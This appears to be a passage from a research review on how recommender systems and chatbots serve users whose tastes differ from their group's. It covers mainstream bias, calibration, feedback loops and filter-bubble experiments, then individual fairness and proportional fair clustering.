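With collaborative filtering, the error for grey sheep (users with unusual tastes) was 2.2% higher than for all users on MovieLens and 9.1% higher on FilmTrust. Switching to a content-based model cut the error for grey sheep by 5.4% on MovieLens and 11.4% on FilmTrust. The MovieLens figures are very weak evidence, because they come from 18 people and the margin of error is several times larger than the differences, but the FilmTrust result is stronger. On FilmTrust, the content-based model also reduced the error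 slightly for users in general, though much less than for grey sheep.

Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett chose the cut-off for grey sheep that gave the lowest error for the remaining users, so in effect they defined grey sheep as users whose removal lowers the error for everyone else. On FilmTrust, setting the grey sheep aside reduced the average error by 1.3%. Setting them aside does no harm if the system serves them in another way, but a developer who deleted them as outliers would see the same improvement.

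This detector would miss most dissenting members. Suppose a cluster's centre likes five things and dislikes five others, and one member agrees except that they dislike one of the first five and like one of the second. The member's correlation with the centre is still 0.6, far above the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3 that worked best on the two datasets. The system would keep this person in the cluster and go on recommending the thing they dislike. The content-based remedy could still help, but the system would have to apply it only to the two items they disagree on.

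### Mainstream and niche listeners

Users with unusual tastes can also get worse recommendations because they like things that few other people have rated. Popularity bias is a system's tendency to recommend popular items too often, while mainstream bias is its tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream tastes. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) separates the two because popularity bias describes items and does not show how well a system serves different users.

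In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) measured mainstream bias on the music platform Last.fm. They compared 2,074 "beyond-mainstream" listeners, whose favourite artists differed most from the platform's overall favourites, with the same number of mainstream listeners. They then grouped the beyond-mainstream listeners' tracks by sound into four clusters and assigned each of these listeners to the cluster they played most, after adjusting for cluster size. Each cluster is named after its most typical genre, so "hard rock" also includes other energetic music with vocals, such as punk and hip-hop.

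Four algorithms predicted how often each person had played a track, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. One used only averages, two used similar listeners, and one used matrix factorisation, which represents each user and track as a short list of numbers. The table gives the average error.

| Listeners | Number | Averages | Similar listeners | Similar listeners and averages | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
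| Mainstream | 2,074 | 61.3 | 68.5 | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| Beyond mainstream | 2,074 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 67.6 | 57.8 |
| Hard rock | 919 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 59.7 |
| Folk | 369 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 | 57.2 |
| Electronica | 642 | 62.3 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 56.6 |
| Ambient | 143 | 60.6 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.2 |

All four algorithms had a higher error for beyond-mainstream listeners than for mainstream listeners, by 3.6% to 6.6%. But the error varied widely among beyond-mainstream listeners. Every algorithm had its highest error for hard-rock listeners. Two of the four, including the most accurate, had a lower error for ambient listeners than for mainstream listeners, though that difference was not statistically significant.

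The hard-rock group was the largest of the four and the ambient group the smallest, so being in a large group did not guarantee good recommendations. Similarity within the group may have mattered more. Ambient listeners had similar tastes and also played music from other groups, while hard-rock listeners differed most among themselves and played the least music from other groups. Four groups are too few to tell which of these differences was responsible, but the pattern fits what we would expect from variation within groups. A system can easily serve a small group with similar tastes once it has found that group, but membership in a large, mixed group is a poor predictor of what many of its members like.

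An earlier study suggests that the amount of data on a user can matter more than how mainstream their tastes are. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) compared 1,000 Last.fm users with the least mainstream tastes, 1,000 near the median and 1,000 with the most mainstream tastes. With matrix factorisation, the errors for the three groups were 38.5, 30.6 and 37.3 respectively. The least mainstream users had the highest errors with every personalised algorithm, but only slightly higher than the most mainstream users. The middle group had much lower errors, probably because its members had played about 715 artists each, compared with about 500 in the other groups.

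Better algorithms may narrow the gap. The main counter-evidence is *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022), which tested three stronger algorithms on the same 3,000 people. A fifth of each person's artists were hidden, and each algorithm was scored on how often it ranked a hidden artist above one the person hadn't played. The best algorithm did this 95.7% of the time for the least mainstream users and 96.1% for the most mainstream. But the system was ranking about 305,000 artists, so even a score of 96% means that an average of some 12,000 artists came ahead of each hidden one. The measure is therefore weak evidence about the ten or so recommendations a listener would actually see. For the least mainstream users, the artists in those recommendations were still on average 3.7 times as popular as the ones they had played, compared with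 3.1 times for the most mainstream.

The same study set up twelve simulated accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music and found no evidence of popularity bias. With only four accounts per level of mainstream taste, it could have missed a moderate bias. It also could not measure whether real listeners would have liked what the services recommended.

### Giving more weight to badly served users

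Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a system can do well by its own standard while serving some people badly. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023), in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, change the standard by giving each user $u$ a weight $\omega(u)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_u \omega(u)\,\mathcal{L}_u$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the model's loss on that user's choices. They first train a model without weights and measure how well it serves each user on held-out choices. They then rank the users and train again, with weights that rise smoothly from the best-served user to the worst-served. At the strongest setting, the worst-served user counts 80 times as much as the best-served. Meta reward modelling gives hard-to-predict chatbot users extra weight for the same reason.

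The results below are for that setting. Accuracy here means nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right items are nearer the top of a list.

| Data | Change for worst-served fifth | Change for best-served fifth | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | +3.9% | −1.1% | 0.553, 0.558 |
| Beer (BeerAdvocate) | +3.0% | −2.5% | 0.689, 0.672 |
| Digital music (Amazon) | +5.5% | −5.2% | 0.346, 0.346 |
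| Instruments (Amazon) | +4.5% | −2.9% | 0.361, 0.361 |

On three datasets, the badly served users gained with almost no loss in the average score. On BeerAdvocate, the other four fifths of users all did worse. A large gap remained on every dataset. On MovieLens, the worst-served fifth still scored about 0.34 after reweighting, while the best-served fifth scored about 0.73. Even an 80-fold weight closed little of the gap, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of useful information about these users, which reweighting cannot supply.

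Giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes worked less well. When Li and colleagues gave it to users whose choices overlapped least with other people's, the worst-served fifth lost accuracy on two of the four datasets. Many users with unusual histories already got good recommendations, so the extra weight went to people who did not need it. Developers should look for users who get bad results instead of assuming that everyone with unusual tastes does.

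An overall accuracy score can still hide dissent on a single matter, so finding dissenting members would mean measuring accuracy separately for each matter.

### Keeping minor interests in proportion

A system can also record a user's interest correctly and still leave it out of its recommendations. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the system has only these totals, predicting romance every time is most accurate, just as always giving gentle feedback suited the most users in the feedback example. A list of ten recommendations chosen for accuracy would therefore contain ten romances.

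Even if a recommender accounts for popularity, it may still rank ten romances above the best action film for this viewer. In MovieLens data, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be someone's choice as the tenth most popular. The tenth romance therefore has a relative probability of $0.7/2.1 = 0.33$ for this viewer, which is still higher than the best action film's 0.30.

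Calibrated recommendation reorders the list so that it reflects the proportions in the person's history. It chooses the set of films $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in I} s(i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_g p(g)\log\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}$$

The first sum is the total of the films' predicted scores. The second is the KL divergence between each genre $g$'s share of the viewer's history, $p(g)$, and its share of the list, $\tilde q(g)$. $\lambda$ controls how much weight matching these shares gets relative to the predicted scores. Steck mixes 1% of the historical share into the list's share because the penalty would otherwise be infinite whenever the list omitted a genre in the viewer's history.

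With no action films among the ten, the penalty is 1.13. One action film cuts it to 0.15, two cut it to 0.03 and three bring it to zero. The first film from a neglected interest reduces the penalty most, so the method protects even very small interests. If action made up only 3% of the viewer's history, the penalty would still be lower with one action film in ten (0.04) than with none (0.11).

Calibration suits someone whose tastes depart from their group's better than increasing diversity does, because it follows the person's own history. With only two genres, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action, and with more genres it would include documentaries that this viewer has never chosen. Calibration may not reduce engagement much. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, tested calibration as a way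 to reduce popularity bias on a live service and found that it maintained users' interest.

Calibration can protect a taste that differs from the group's only if the system has a category for that taste. It also relies on the person's history as an accurate record of what they want, but that history depends on what the system has shown them.

### How a dissenter comes to look typical

Most recommender systems learn from choices that their own recommendations have influenced. This creates a feedback loop, which can gradually erase the evidence that someone dissents:

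1. The system shows a dissenting member items that are typical of the group.
2. The person picks one because the list contains nothing better.
3. The system records the choice as a preference.
4. The next round of training moves the person's estimated taste towards the group's.
5. The next list contains even less of what the person wanted.

Suppose a listener wants jazz 90% of the time but belongs to a group that plays it 10% of the time. The system starts with a history of ten of the listener's plays, nine of them jazz. It fills each ten-track playlist by weighting the listener's history and the group's average equally, and the listener plays every track.

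| Round | Jazz in playlist | Jazz in listener's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 54% |
| 4 | 32% | 49% |

After four rounds, the listener appears from the record to have no strong feelings about jazz, though their taste has not changed. Shrinkage would normally correct a poor estimate by giving more weight to the listener's own record as it grew. But this record is distorted, so the extra weight would slow the drift without recovering the original 90%. The loop would stop if the listener skipped the tracks they disliked and the system recorded the skips.

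In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran a similar loop for 20 rounds on MovieLens, where women are a minority of users and contributed about a quarter of the ratings. In each round, simulated users added some of their recommended films to their records. With all three algorithms tested, the recorded tastes of men and women became more alike. Women's records moved further from their starting point than men's did, towards the original average for all users. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the system's record of each person changed. The simulated users picked films purely by their position in the list, so the experiment shows what happens if people take what a system offers but doesn't measure how often they do.

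Users in another simulation chose items partly by taste and partly by their position in a list. For *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 people with fixed tastes, who knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item. A user would pick the tenth item on a list over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than 6.3 times as much. The researchers measured how much each person's choices overlapped with those of their most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, based on everyone's true tastes.

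When the system trained only once, people's choices overlapped slightly more than their tastes justified, and this extra overlap soon disappeared. When it retrained every round on choices it had influenced, the extra overlap kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every kind of recommendation except random ones. The people who lost the most enjoyment generally had the most extra overlap with their nearest neighbour. Tastes were fixed, so the extra overlap could not have come from people growing to like the same things.

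Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms record what the system was showing when a person made each choice. Playing the only available track would then count as weaker evidence of taste than picking a track over several good alternatives. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data increased enjoyment and reduced the extra overlap in what users chose.

Dissenters can also disappear from the data by leaving. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform with two groups that start at about equal size. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to come from whichever group is larger. One group ends up with 8.9% of the users. A developer who looked only at the remaining users could conclude that hardly anyone had ever shared the missing users' preferences.

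### Filter bubbles

Recommender systems can serve people badly, narrow what they see, or change their views, and any one of these effects can occur without the others. The popular claim about filter bubbles, in which recommendations keep showing people what they already like or believe, is that they narrow what people see and make their views more extreme. An ambient fan who hears only ambient music has a narrow range but may be delighted with it. A jazz fan whose playlist covers ten genres, none of them jazz, has a wide range and bad recommendations. Both cases could occur without any change in the listener's taste.

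Personalised recommendations do not always narrow what people see. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of a study of YouTube, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. If so, users' own choices contribute more to radical viewing than the recommendations do. This may be good for democracy, but the same pull towards the mainstream gives fans of obscure music worse recommendations. A system that relies only on other people's choices cannot tell whether a rare taste is harmful.

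Experiments on political opinion have mostly found small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes four experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues ran with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. The team altered the recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", sequences of increasingly extreme videos. This changed what people watched, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term. University of Pennsylvania researchers report that participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years.

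*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that did find a change. It randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

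Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This may explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. Their participants had already used the algorithm, so its influence could have persisted.

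The X result shows that a feed can change opinions, but it only weakly supports the filter-bubble claim. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media, and the average shift was in one political direction, whereas a filter bubble should move conservatives and liberals further apart. A small effect on opinion also doesn't show that a recommender serves its users well, because a person with unusual tastes can get bad recommendations for years without changing their opinions.

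### What carries over to chatbots

Recommender systems serve people badly when they rely on neighbours who resemble them in general but differ on the matter at hand. This finding is the most likely to carry over to chatbots, which run the same risk whenever they use clusters, shared reward models or group labels. Language models that recommend films are an intermediate case, and the identity sentences that Gan and Dong tested moved the models' recommendations towards the group's favourites. The content-based remedy also carries over, and should be easier to apply because chatbot users can state preferences, such as a dislike of sentimental endings, that a film recommender has to infer from old ratings.

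Popularity bias carries over less directly to language models. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend a song until enough people have played it, but a language model can write blunt feedback even if only one user wants it. A rare preference is a problem mainly when the reference model almost never writes answers that fit it, because training then has few such answers to reward.

Calibration suits only some of a chatbot's choices. A viewer who watches 70% romance and 30% action wants both at different times, and a calibrated list of ten films can include seven romances and three action films. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time. It could use calibration to vary its dinner suggestions over a month, but a user who always wants blunt feedback should get it every time, even if few others in their group want it.

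Whether the feedback loop carries over to chatbots depends on what the developer records. Suppose a chatbot shows a dissenter who wants blunt feedback two gentle reviews of their draft, and they choose the shorter one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on this pair learns about length, because both reviews were equally gentle. But if the developer counts every answer the user accepts without complaint as a success, each gentle review becomes further evidence that this person likes gentle feedback. This could distort the record faster than a film recommender's loop does, since a user shown only one answer has no alternative to pick. The developer can avoid this by occasionally offering a blunt version and by counting silence as weaker evidence than a stated preference.

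The numbers from recommender systems do not apply directly to chatbots. A 5% error in predicting play counts, for example, has no equivalent in a conversation about a job application. The experiments on political opinion are also a poor guide to how much a chatbot could change a dissenter's mind, because YouTube and X select material that other people have made, while a chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer a user's objections.

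## Individual fairness and fair clustering

Users with unusual tastes often get worse service, but worse service is not always unfair. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of fairness precise enough to test a system against. One, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Another limits how far a person or group may be from the nearest cluster centre. How much either helps someone who disagrees with their group depends on what counts as similar and how many others share the disagreement.

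### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced individual fairness with an example of group-typical answers. An advertising network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", and a bank used the segment to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Their condition applies to any two people $x$ and $y$:

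$$D(M_x, M_y) \le d(x,y)$$

$M_x$ lists the probability of each answer the system could give person $x$. $D$ measures how much two people's probabilities differ, for example by total variation distance. $d(x,y)$ is the distance between the two people for the task, here from 0 to 1. If two people are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting a particular answer may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

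What individual fairness requires depends on which differences between people $d$ counts. Suppose the system in the feedback example has each user's preference and always gives gentle feedback to the 80 users who want it.

| What the distance counts | Distance between a typical member and a dissenter | How often dissenters may get blunt feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Group traits that they share | 0 | Never |
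| Fifty preferences equally, of which they differ on one | 0.02 | Up to 2% of the time |
| Preference for bluntness alone | 1 | Any amount, including never |

Under the first two distances, the dissenter must get the group's answer. The second is a particular problem because dissenting members resemble their group on most matters, and it is also a likely choice. In *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020) apply the condition of Dwork and colleagues to clusters by giving each person a probability of being assigned to each centre. Their method works with any measure of similarity, but they suggest that the distance used for clustering is a natural choice, and that distance usually covers all matters together.

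The third distance permits blunt feedback but doesn't require it. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same answer always satisfies their condition. Under their framework, the system uses whichever permitted rule minimises a loss function, which the business using the system may define. The dissenters get blunt feedback only if the loss reflects what users want.

Measuring distance by preferred bluntness protects dissenters more when there are other clusters. Suppose a second cluster has 80 users who want blunt feedback. The 20 dissenters in the first cluster want the same, so their distance from these 80 users is zero, and the system must treat all 100 alike. It could still give all of them gentle feedback, but if it gives the 80 blunt feedback, it must give the 20 dissenters blunt feedback too.

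A dissenter could prove a breach of this rule by finding just one user elsewhere who has the same preference and gets the answer they both want. This fits the requirement in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, that under any definition of individual fairness, unfairness should be provable with finite evidence based on comparisons.

### How many people earn a centre

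Research on fair clustering starts from the problem of having fewer centres than people. If a system has $k$ centres for $n$ people, each centre serves $n/k$ people on average, so a group of that size has a reasonable claim to a centre.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, turn this into a guarantee for each person. They ask where a county should put $k$ hospitals. They object to the maximin rule, which would minimise the longest journey, because it ignores population density and rural residents reasonably expect to travel further than city residents. They define person $i$'s radius $r(i)$ as the smallest distance from $i$ within which at least $n/k$ of the $n$ residents live, counting $i$. Under the radius guarantee, each person $i$ has a centre no further away than $r(i)$.

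*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) proposes a proportionality guarantee for groups instead. No group of at least $n/k$ people may have an available centre that every member would prefer to their current one. The group can be any set of people, so the guarantee could protect 20 dissenters even if nobody had thought of them as a group.

In the feedback example, four centres make the threshold 25 people. Each dissenter shares a position with 19 others, and the next nearest users are 10 away, so the dissenter's radius is 10. A centre at 0 is within that radius, so the system can give all 20 dissenters gentle feedback and still meet the guarantee. With five centres, the threshold falls to 20 and the radius to 0, so the guarantee requires a centre at exactly 10. The last column of the table shows what happens if 99 users want gentle feedback and one wants blunt feedback.

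| Centres | People needed | Furthest allowed centre, 20 dissenters | Furthest allowed centre, lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 99 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lone dissenter is guaranteed a centre only when there are as many centres as people, and then the system is no longer grouping anyone. Chen and colleagues list this restriction as an advantage because it makes their guarantee robust to outliers. That is reasonable if the outlier is a data error, but less so if it is a person with a stable preference.

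A system can do better than these guarantees require. With four centres and only bluntness to consider, K-means would put one centre at 0 and another at 10. But the guarantee's threshold can make the result depend on an arbitrary choice. When preferences lie on a single line, Jung and colleagues satisfy the radius guarantee by sorting people and making every $\lceil n/k \rceil$th person a centre. With four centres, counting from the gentle end picks the 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th people, and the last of these wants blunt feedback. Counting from the blunt end picks four people who all want gentle feedback. Both results satisfy the guarantee, but only the first gives the 20 people who want blunt feedback a centre at 10. With five centres, counting from either end puts a centre there.

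Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If there are two centres and two clusters, containing 40% and 60% of the people, their main algorithm may put both centres in the larger cluster, because 40% is below the threshold of a half.

### Why the two guarantees nearly coincide

Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, prove that the radius and proportionality guarantees imply each other up to constant factors. A clustering is $\beta$-fair by radius if everyone has a centre within $\beta\, r(i)$. It is $\alpha$-proportional if no group of $n/k$ people has a centre that would cut every member's distance by more than a factor of $\alpha$. If any person can serve as a centre, then:

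- an $\alpha$-proportional clustering is $(1+\alpha)$-fair by radius;
- a clustering that is $\beta$-fair by radius is $2\beta$-proportional, or $(1+\beta)$-proportional if people are the only possible centres.

The first result has a short proof. Proportionality means that if any person $j$ were made a centre, at least one person $i$ among the $n/k$ people within $j$'s radius would not gain by more than a factor of $\alpha$. So $i$ already has a centre within $\alpha\, d(i,j)$. The path from $j$ through $i$ to that centre has length at most $(1+\alpha)\,d(i,j)$, which is at most $(1+\alpha)\,r(j)$. Kellerhals and Peters also show that none of these factors can be smaller.

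The constants make no difference to the 20 dissenters when there are five centres, because their radius is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. They matter for people whose preferences are close but not identical. If the 20 wanted values spread between 9 and 10, a factor of 2 could leave some of them with their nearest centre up to 2 points away, but it would still rule out a nearest centre at 0.

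### What is achievable, and what it costs

These guarantees cannot always be met exactly. Jung and colleagues give an example with 12 people at the corners of three small squares that are far apart, and four centres. Everyone has two neighbours one side away, so everyone's radius is one side. But at least one square gets at most one centre, and the person at the opposite corner from it is $\sqrt 2$ sides away. Deciding whether an exact solution exists is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

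A factor of 2 is always achievable by radius. The algorithm of Jung and colleagues works as follows:

1. Calculate everyone's radius.
2. Make the remaining person $s$ with the smallest radius a centre.
3. Remove everyone whose distance from $s$ is at most their own radius plus $r(s)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody remains.

Each person removed has a radius at least as large as $r(s)$, so their centre is within twice their own radius. The circles around the chosen centres don't overlap and each contains at least $n/k$ people, so there are at most $k$ centres.

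For proportionality, Chen and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 2 and that their method always achieves $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. It expands a circle around every possible centre at the same speed and opens a centre when its circle contains $n/k$ unassigned people, who are then assigned to it. Each open centre's circle keeps expanding, and any unassigned people it reaches are assigned to that centre too.

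Fairness of this kind can increase the total distance between people and their centres, and the increase may fall on people with rare preferences. Jung and colleagues describe six people on a line, with two at 0, two at 1, one far to the left and one far to the right. If the last two are at −100 and 100 and there are three centres, the standard methods give each outlier a centre and make the two pairs share one, for a total distance of 2. The guarantees entitle each pair to its own centre, which leaves one centre for the two outliers. The total distance rises to about 100, all of it borne by one person. So a lone dissenter with extreme preferences can be better off under ordinary clustering, which puts a centre near them because leaving them without one would add so much to the total distance.

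On real addresses the cost was moderate on average but high for some. Jung and colleagues placed 100 centres in each of two American counties:

| County and method | Worst ratio of distance to radius | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax, fair method | 1.34 | 1,374 m | 10,003 m |
| Fairfax, K-means | 1.46 | 1,217 m | 5,662 m |
| Allegheny, fair method | 1.34 | 1,903 m | 11,616 m |
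| Allegheny, K-means | 1.57 | 1,632 m | 6,184 m |

The average distance was 13% and 17% longer than with K-means, and the longest distance nearly doubled. A few residents of sparsely populated areas had the longest journeys, and their position resembles that of people with rare tastes.

Later algorithms control total distance better. *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering* (Mahabadi and Vakilian, 2020) shows that the clustering with the lowest total distance can be arbitrarily unfair by radius. On three datasets, its method reduced total distance by an average factor of 1.86 compared with the method of Jung and colleagues, but worsened the fairness ratio by a factor of 1.26. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (Vakilian and Yalçıner, 2021) gives an algorithm that guarantees everyone a centre within three times the target distance, with a total distance at most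 about 7.1 times that of the best clustering that meets the target exactly.

A few extra centres may also be enough to do fairly well on both proportionality and the K-means objective. Chen and colleagues found that the two conflicted severely on a dataset of network traffic with many outliers. But for up to ten centres, adding at most three more brought the result within a factor of 1.2 of their fair method on proportionality and within a factor of 1.5 of K-means on squared distance.

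### When dissent is scattered

The example so far has assumed that the 20 dissenters agree on everything else, which keeps it simple but is unlikely. In the earlier case, ten matters each split the 100 users 80 to 20, independently of one another. We can define the distance between two people in that case as the number of matters on which they disagree.

On average, about 2.7 users dissent only on bluntness, and about 19.5 are within one matter of that combination of preferences. The radius for a user who dissents only on bluntness is therefore 1 with any number of centres from 6 to 37, and falls to zero only with 38. The centre that is typical on all ten matters is exactly one matter away, so it satisfies the guarantee, but it gives this user the wrong kind of feedback every time.

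The proportionality guarantee looks more promising, because the 20 users who want bluntness can act together even if they disagree about other things. With five centres, they could propose one that is typical in everything except bluntness. If the fully typical centre is currently the closest for all of them, the new one would match each of them on one more matter, so the exact guarantee entitles them to it.

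Under the approximate guarantee that algorithms can always provide, a complaint counts only if every member's distance would shrink by more than a factor of 2.41. About six of the 20 dissent on exactly one other matter, and their distance would shrink from 2 to 1, a factor of only 2, so the group's complaint does not count.

A developer can avoid the problem by applying the guarantee to each important matter separately. If distance is measured on bluntness alone, the 20 are again at distance zero from one another, and five centres are enough. But the system then needs evidence of each person's preference on each of those matters, as it does when users are grouped separately on each matter.

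### Equally good service

Giving everyone the same answer can serve them very unequally. *A New Notion of Individually Fair Clustering* (Chakrabarti, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares how well a system serves people instead of which answers it gives them. One example is a shopping website that chooses $k$ representative users and bases each other user's recommendations on one representative's profile. A user could reasonably complain if similar users had much more suitable representatives.

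Let $\phi(j)$ be the centre that serves person $j$, and $S_j$ the set of people whom $j$ regards as similar. The equitable-service guarantee is

$$d(j,\phi(j)) \le \alpha \min_{j' \in S_j} d(j',\phi(j'))$$

so $j$'s centre may be at most $\alpha$ times as far away as that of the best-served similar person. A weaker version uses the average for similar people instead of the best.

This guarantee has no $n/k$ threshold, so it applies even to a lone dissenter. If the dissenter counts the other 99 users as similar, and the system gives those 99 exactly what they want, it must do the same for the dissenter.

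However, Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that people who are far apart cannot be similar, and they use the same distance to judge how similar people are and how well they are served. If that distance measures only bluntness, dissenters can compare themselves only with one another, and the guarantee holds even if they all get gentle feedback. If the distance covers fifty matters, a mismatch on one barely changes it. The guarantee helps a dissenter most if the developer judges similarity on the other matters and service on the disputed one, which would modify the original proposal.

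A system can also satisfy the guarantee by serving everyone badly. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that $\alpha = 2$ is always achievable when there are at least two centres, and that smaller values are sometimes impossible. But one way to achieve it is to make the two users who are furthest apart the centres, and assign everyone to the further one. Each user's distance from their assigned centre is then between half and all of the distance between the two centres, so nobody's is more than twice anyone else's. In the feedback example, that would mean blunt feedback for the 80 and gentle feedback for the 20.

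To avoid such results, Chakrabarti and colleagues look for the clustering with the smallest maximum distance among those that satisfy the guarantee. They show that satisfying the guarantee can still make this distance arbitrarily many times larger.

### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness. He imagines an admissions system that rejects every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, because it treats everyone identically, but a capable applicant could rightly complain that it is unfair. A chatbot that gives everyone gentle feedback is a milder example of the same problem.

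A defender of individual fairness could reply that such systems are bad in some other way, perhaps unjust or unhelpful, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually includes being able to justify how one treats a person, and that individual fairness is less useful for making machine learning ethical if it permits plainly wrong decisions. The defender's reply also does little to address a dissenter's complaint, which is that the answer doesn't suit them, regardless of what answer other people got.

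Fleisher recommends combining individual fairness with group criteria, such as equal error rates across groups, which can detect biases that appear only in aggregate. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the supposed conflict between the two approaches rests on a misconception. Eva shows in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the condition of Dwork and colleagues is closely related to a group criterion.

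A system can meet group fairness criteria and still fail dissenting members. Suppose 80% of users in one cluster prefer gentle feedback and 20% prefer blunt, while in another cluster the proportions are reversed. If the system gives all users the style that most of their cluster prefers, the error rate is 20% in both clusters, but every dissenter gets the wrong style.

### Who decides which people are similar

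Dwork and colleagues call the distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They also consider letting users choose which attributes a system takes into account, perhaps from a menu of distance measures. That would suit dissenters well, who could ask the system to ignore their age and count their stated preference for bluntness. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether it makes sense to use different measures for different people, and they warn that other attributes may reveal one that a user has asked the system to ignore.

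Another option is to learn the measure from people's judgments. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper proves a weaker guarantee. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask the easier question of whether person $i$ is more similar to person $j$ or to person $k$. They treat the answers as Bradley-Terry choices and learn how much each trait, and each combination of traits, should count. In their experiments, a system that was fair by the learned distance was also approximately fair by the true one.

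Fleisher objects that the people who answer such questions may be biased. A large panel would average out random errors, but not shared prejudices. For example, a panel might be asked whether a 60-year-old who wants blunt feedback is more like a 60-year-old who wants gentle feedback or a 20-year-old who wants blunt feedback. If most of the panel give too much weight to age, the learned distance will too, and the system will have to treat the two 60-year-olds alike. Telling the panel exactly what the distance will be used for should reduce this risk.

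A deeper objection is that similarity depends on prior moral judgments. Fleisher compares two admissions systems. One favours white applicants because a racist environment makes them more likely to succeed, and the other adjusts test scores to correct for black applicants' disadvantages. Each can satisfy individual fairness under a suitable measure of similarity, so the condition alone cannot show which is fair. It also cannot settle whether a user's age should affect how bluntly a chatbot criticises their work.

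Fleisher grants that the condition can still help people apply such judgments consistently once they have made them. For example, a developer who decides that a stated preference should outweigh group traits can build that into the distance metric and then search for pairs of users whom the system treats inconsistently.

Some values may also be impossible to combine into one number. Fleisher describes an admissions committee that cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee is still undecided. If being undecided meant that the two were equally close to the ideal applicant, Claire would be no closer after raising her score, although her application is clearly better. No set of distances can represent the committee's judgments. Fleisher considers replacing distances with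 a partial ranking, but notes that it would constrain a system less. For a chatbot, measuring distance on one matter at a time removes much of the difficulty, because nobody has to weigh bluntness against humour.

### Uses in preference learning

Proportional claims have begun to appear in AI evaluation and training. Leaderboards rank language models by users' votes, so the top few models may all suit the same majority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) selects $k$ models so that any like-minded group making up on the order of $1/k$ of users has some representation. Its algorithms guarantee an approximate version of this, but they must choose which models each user compares, based on earlier answers, and they assume that a user's ranking of models never varies. The paper leaves open how to provide fair representation using existing datasets, which are what most developers have.

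*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects preference training with proportional representation in voting. It notes that the usual definitions require voters to approve sets of candidates or rank all the candidates, but most preference data contains neither approval sets nor full rankings.

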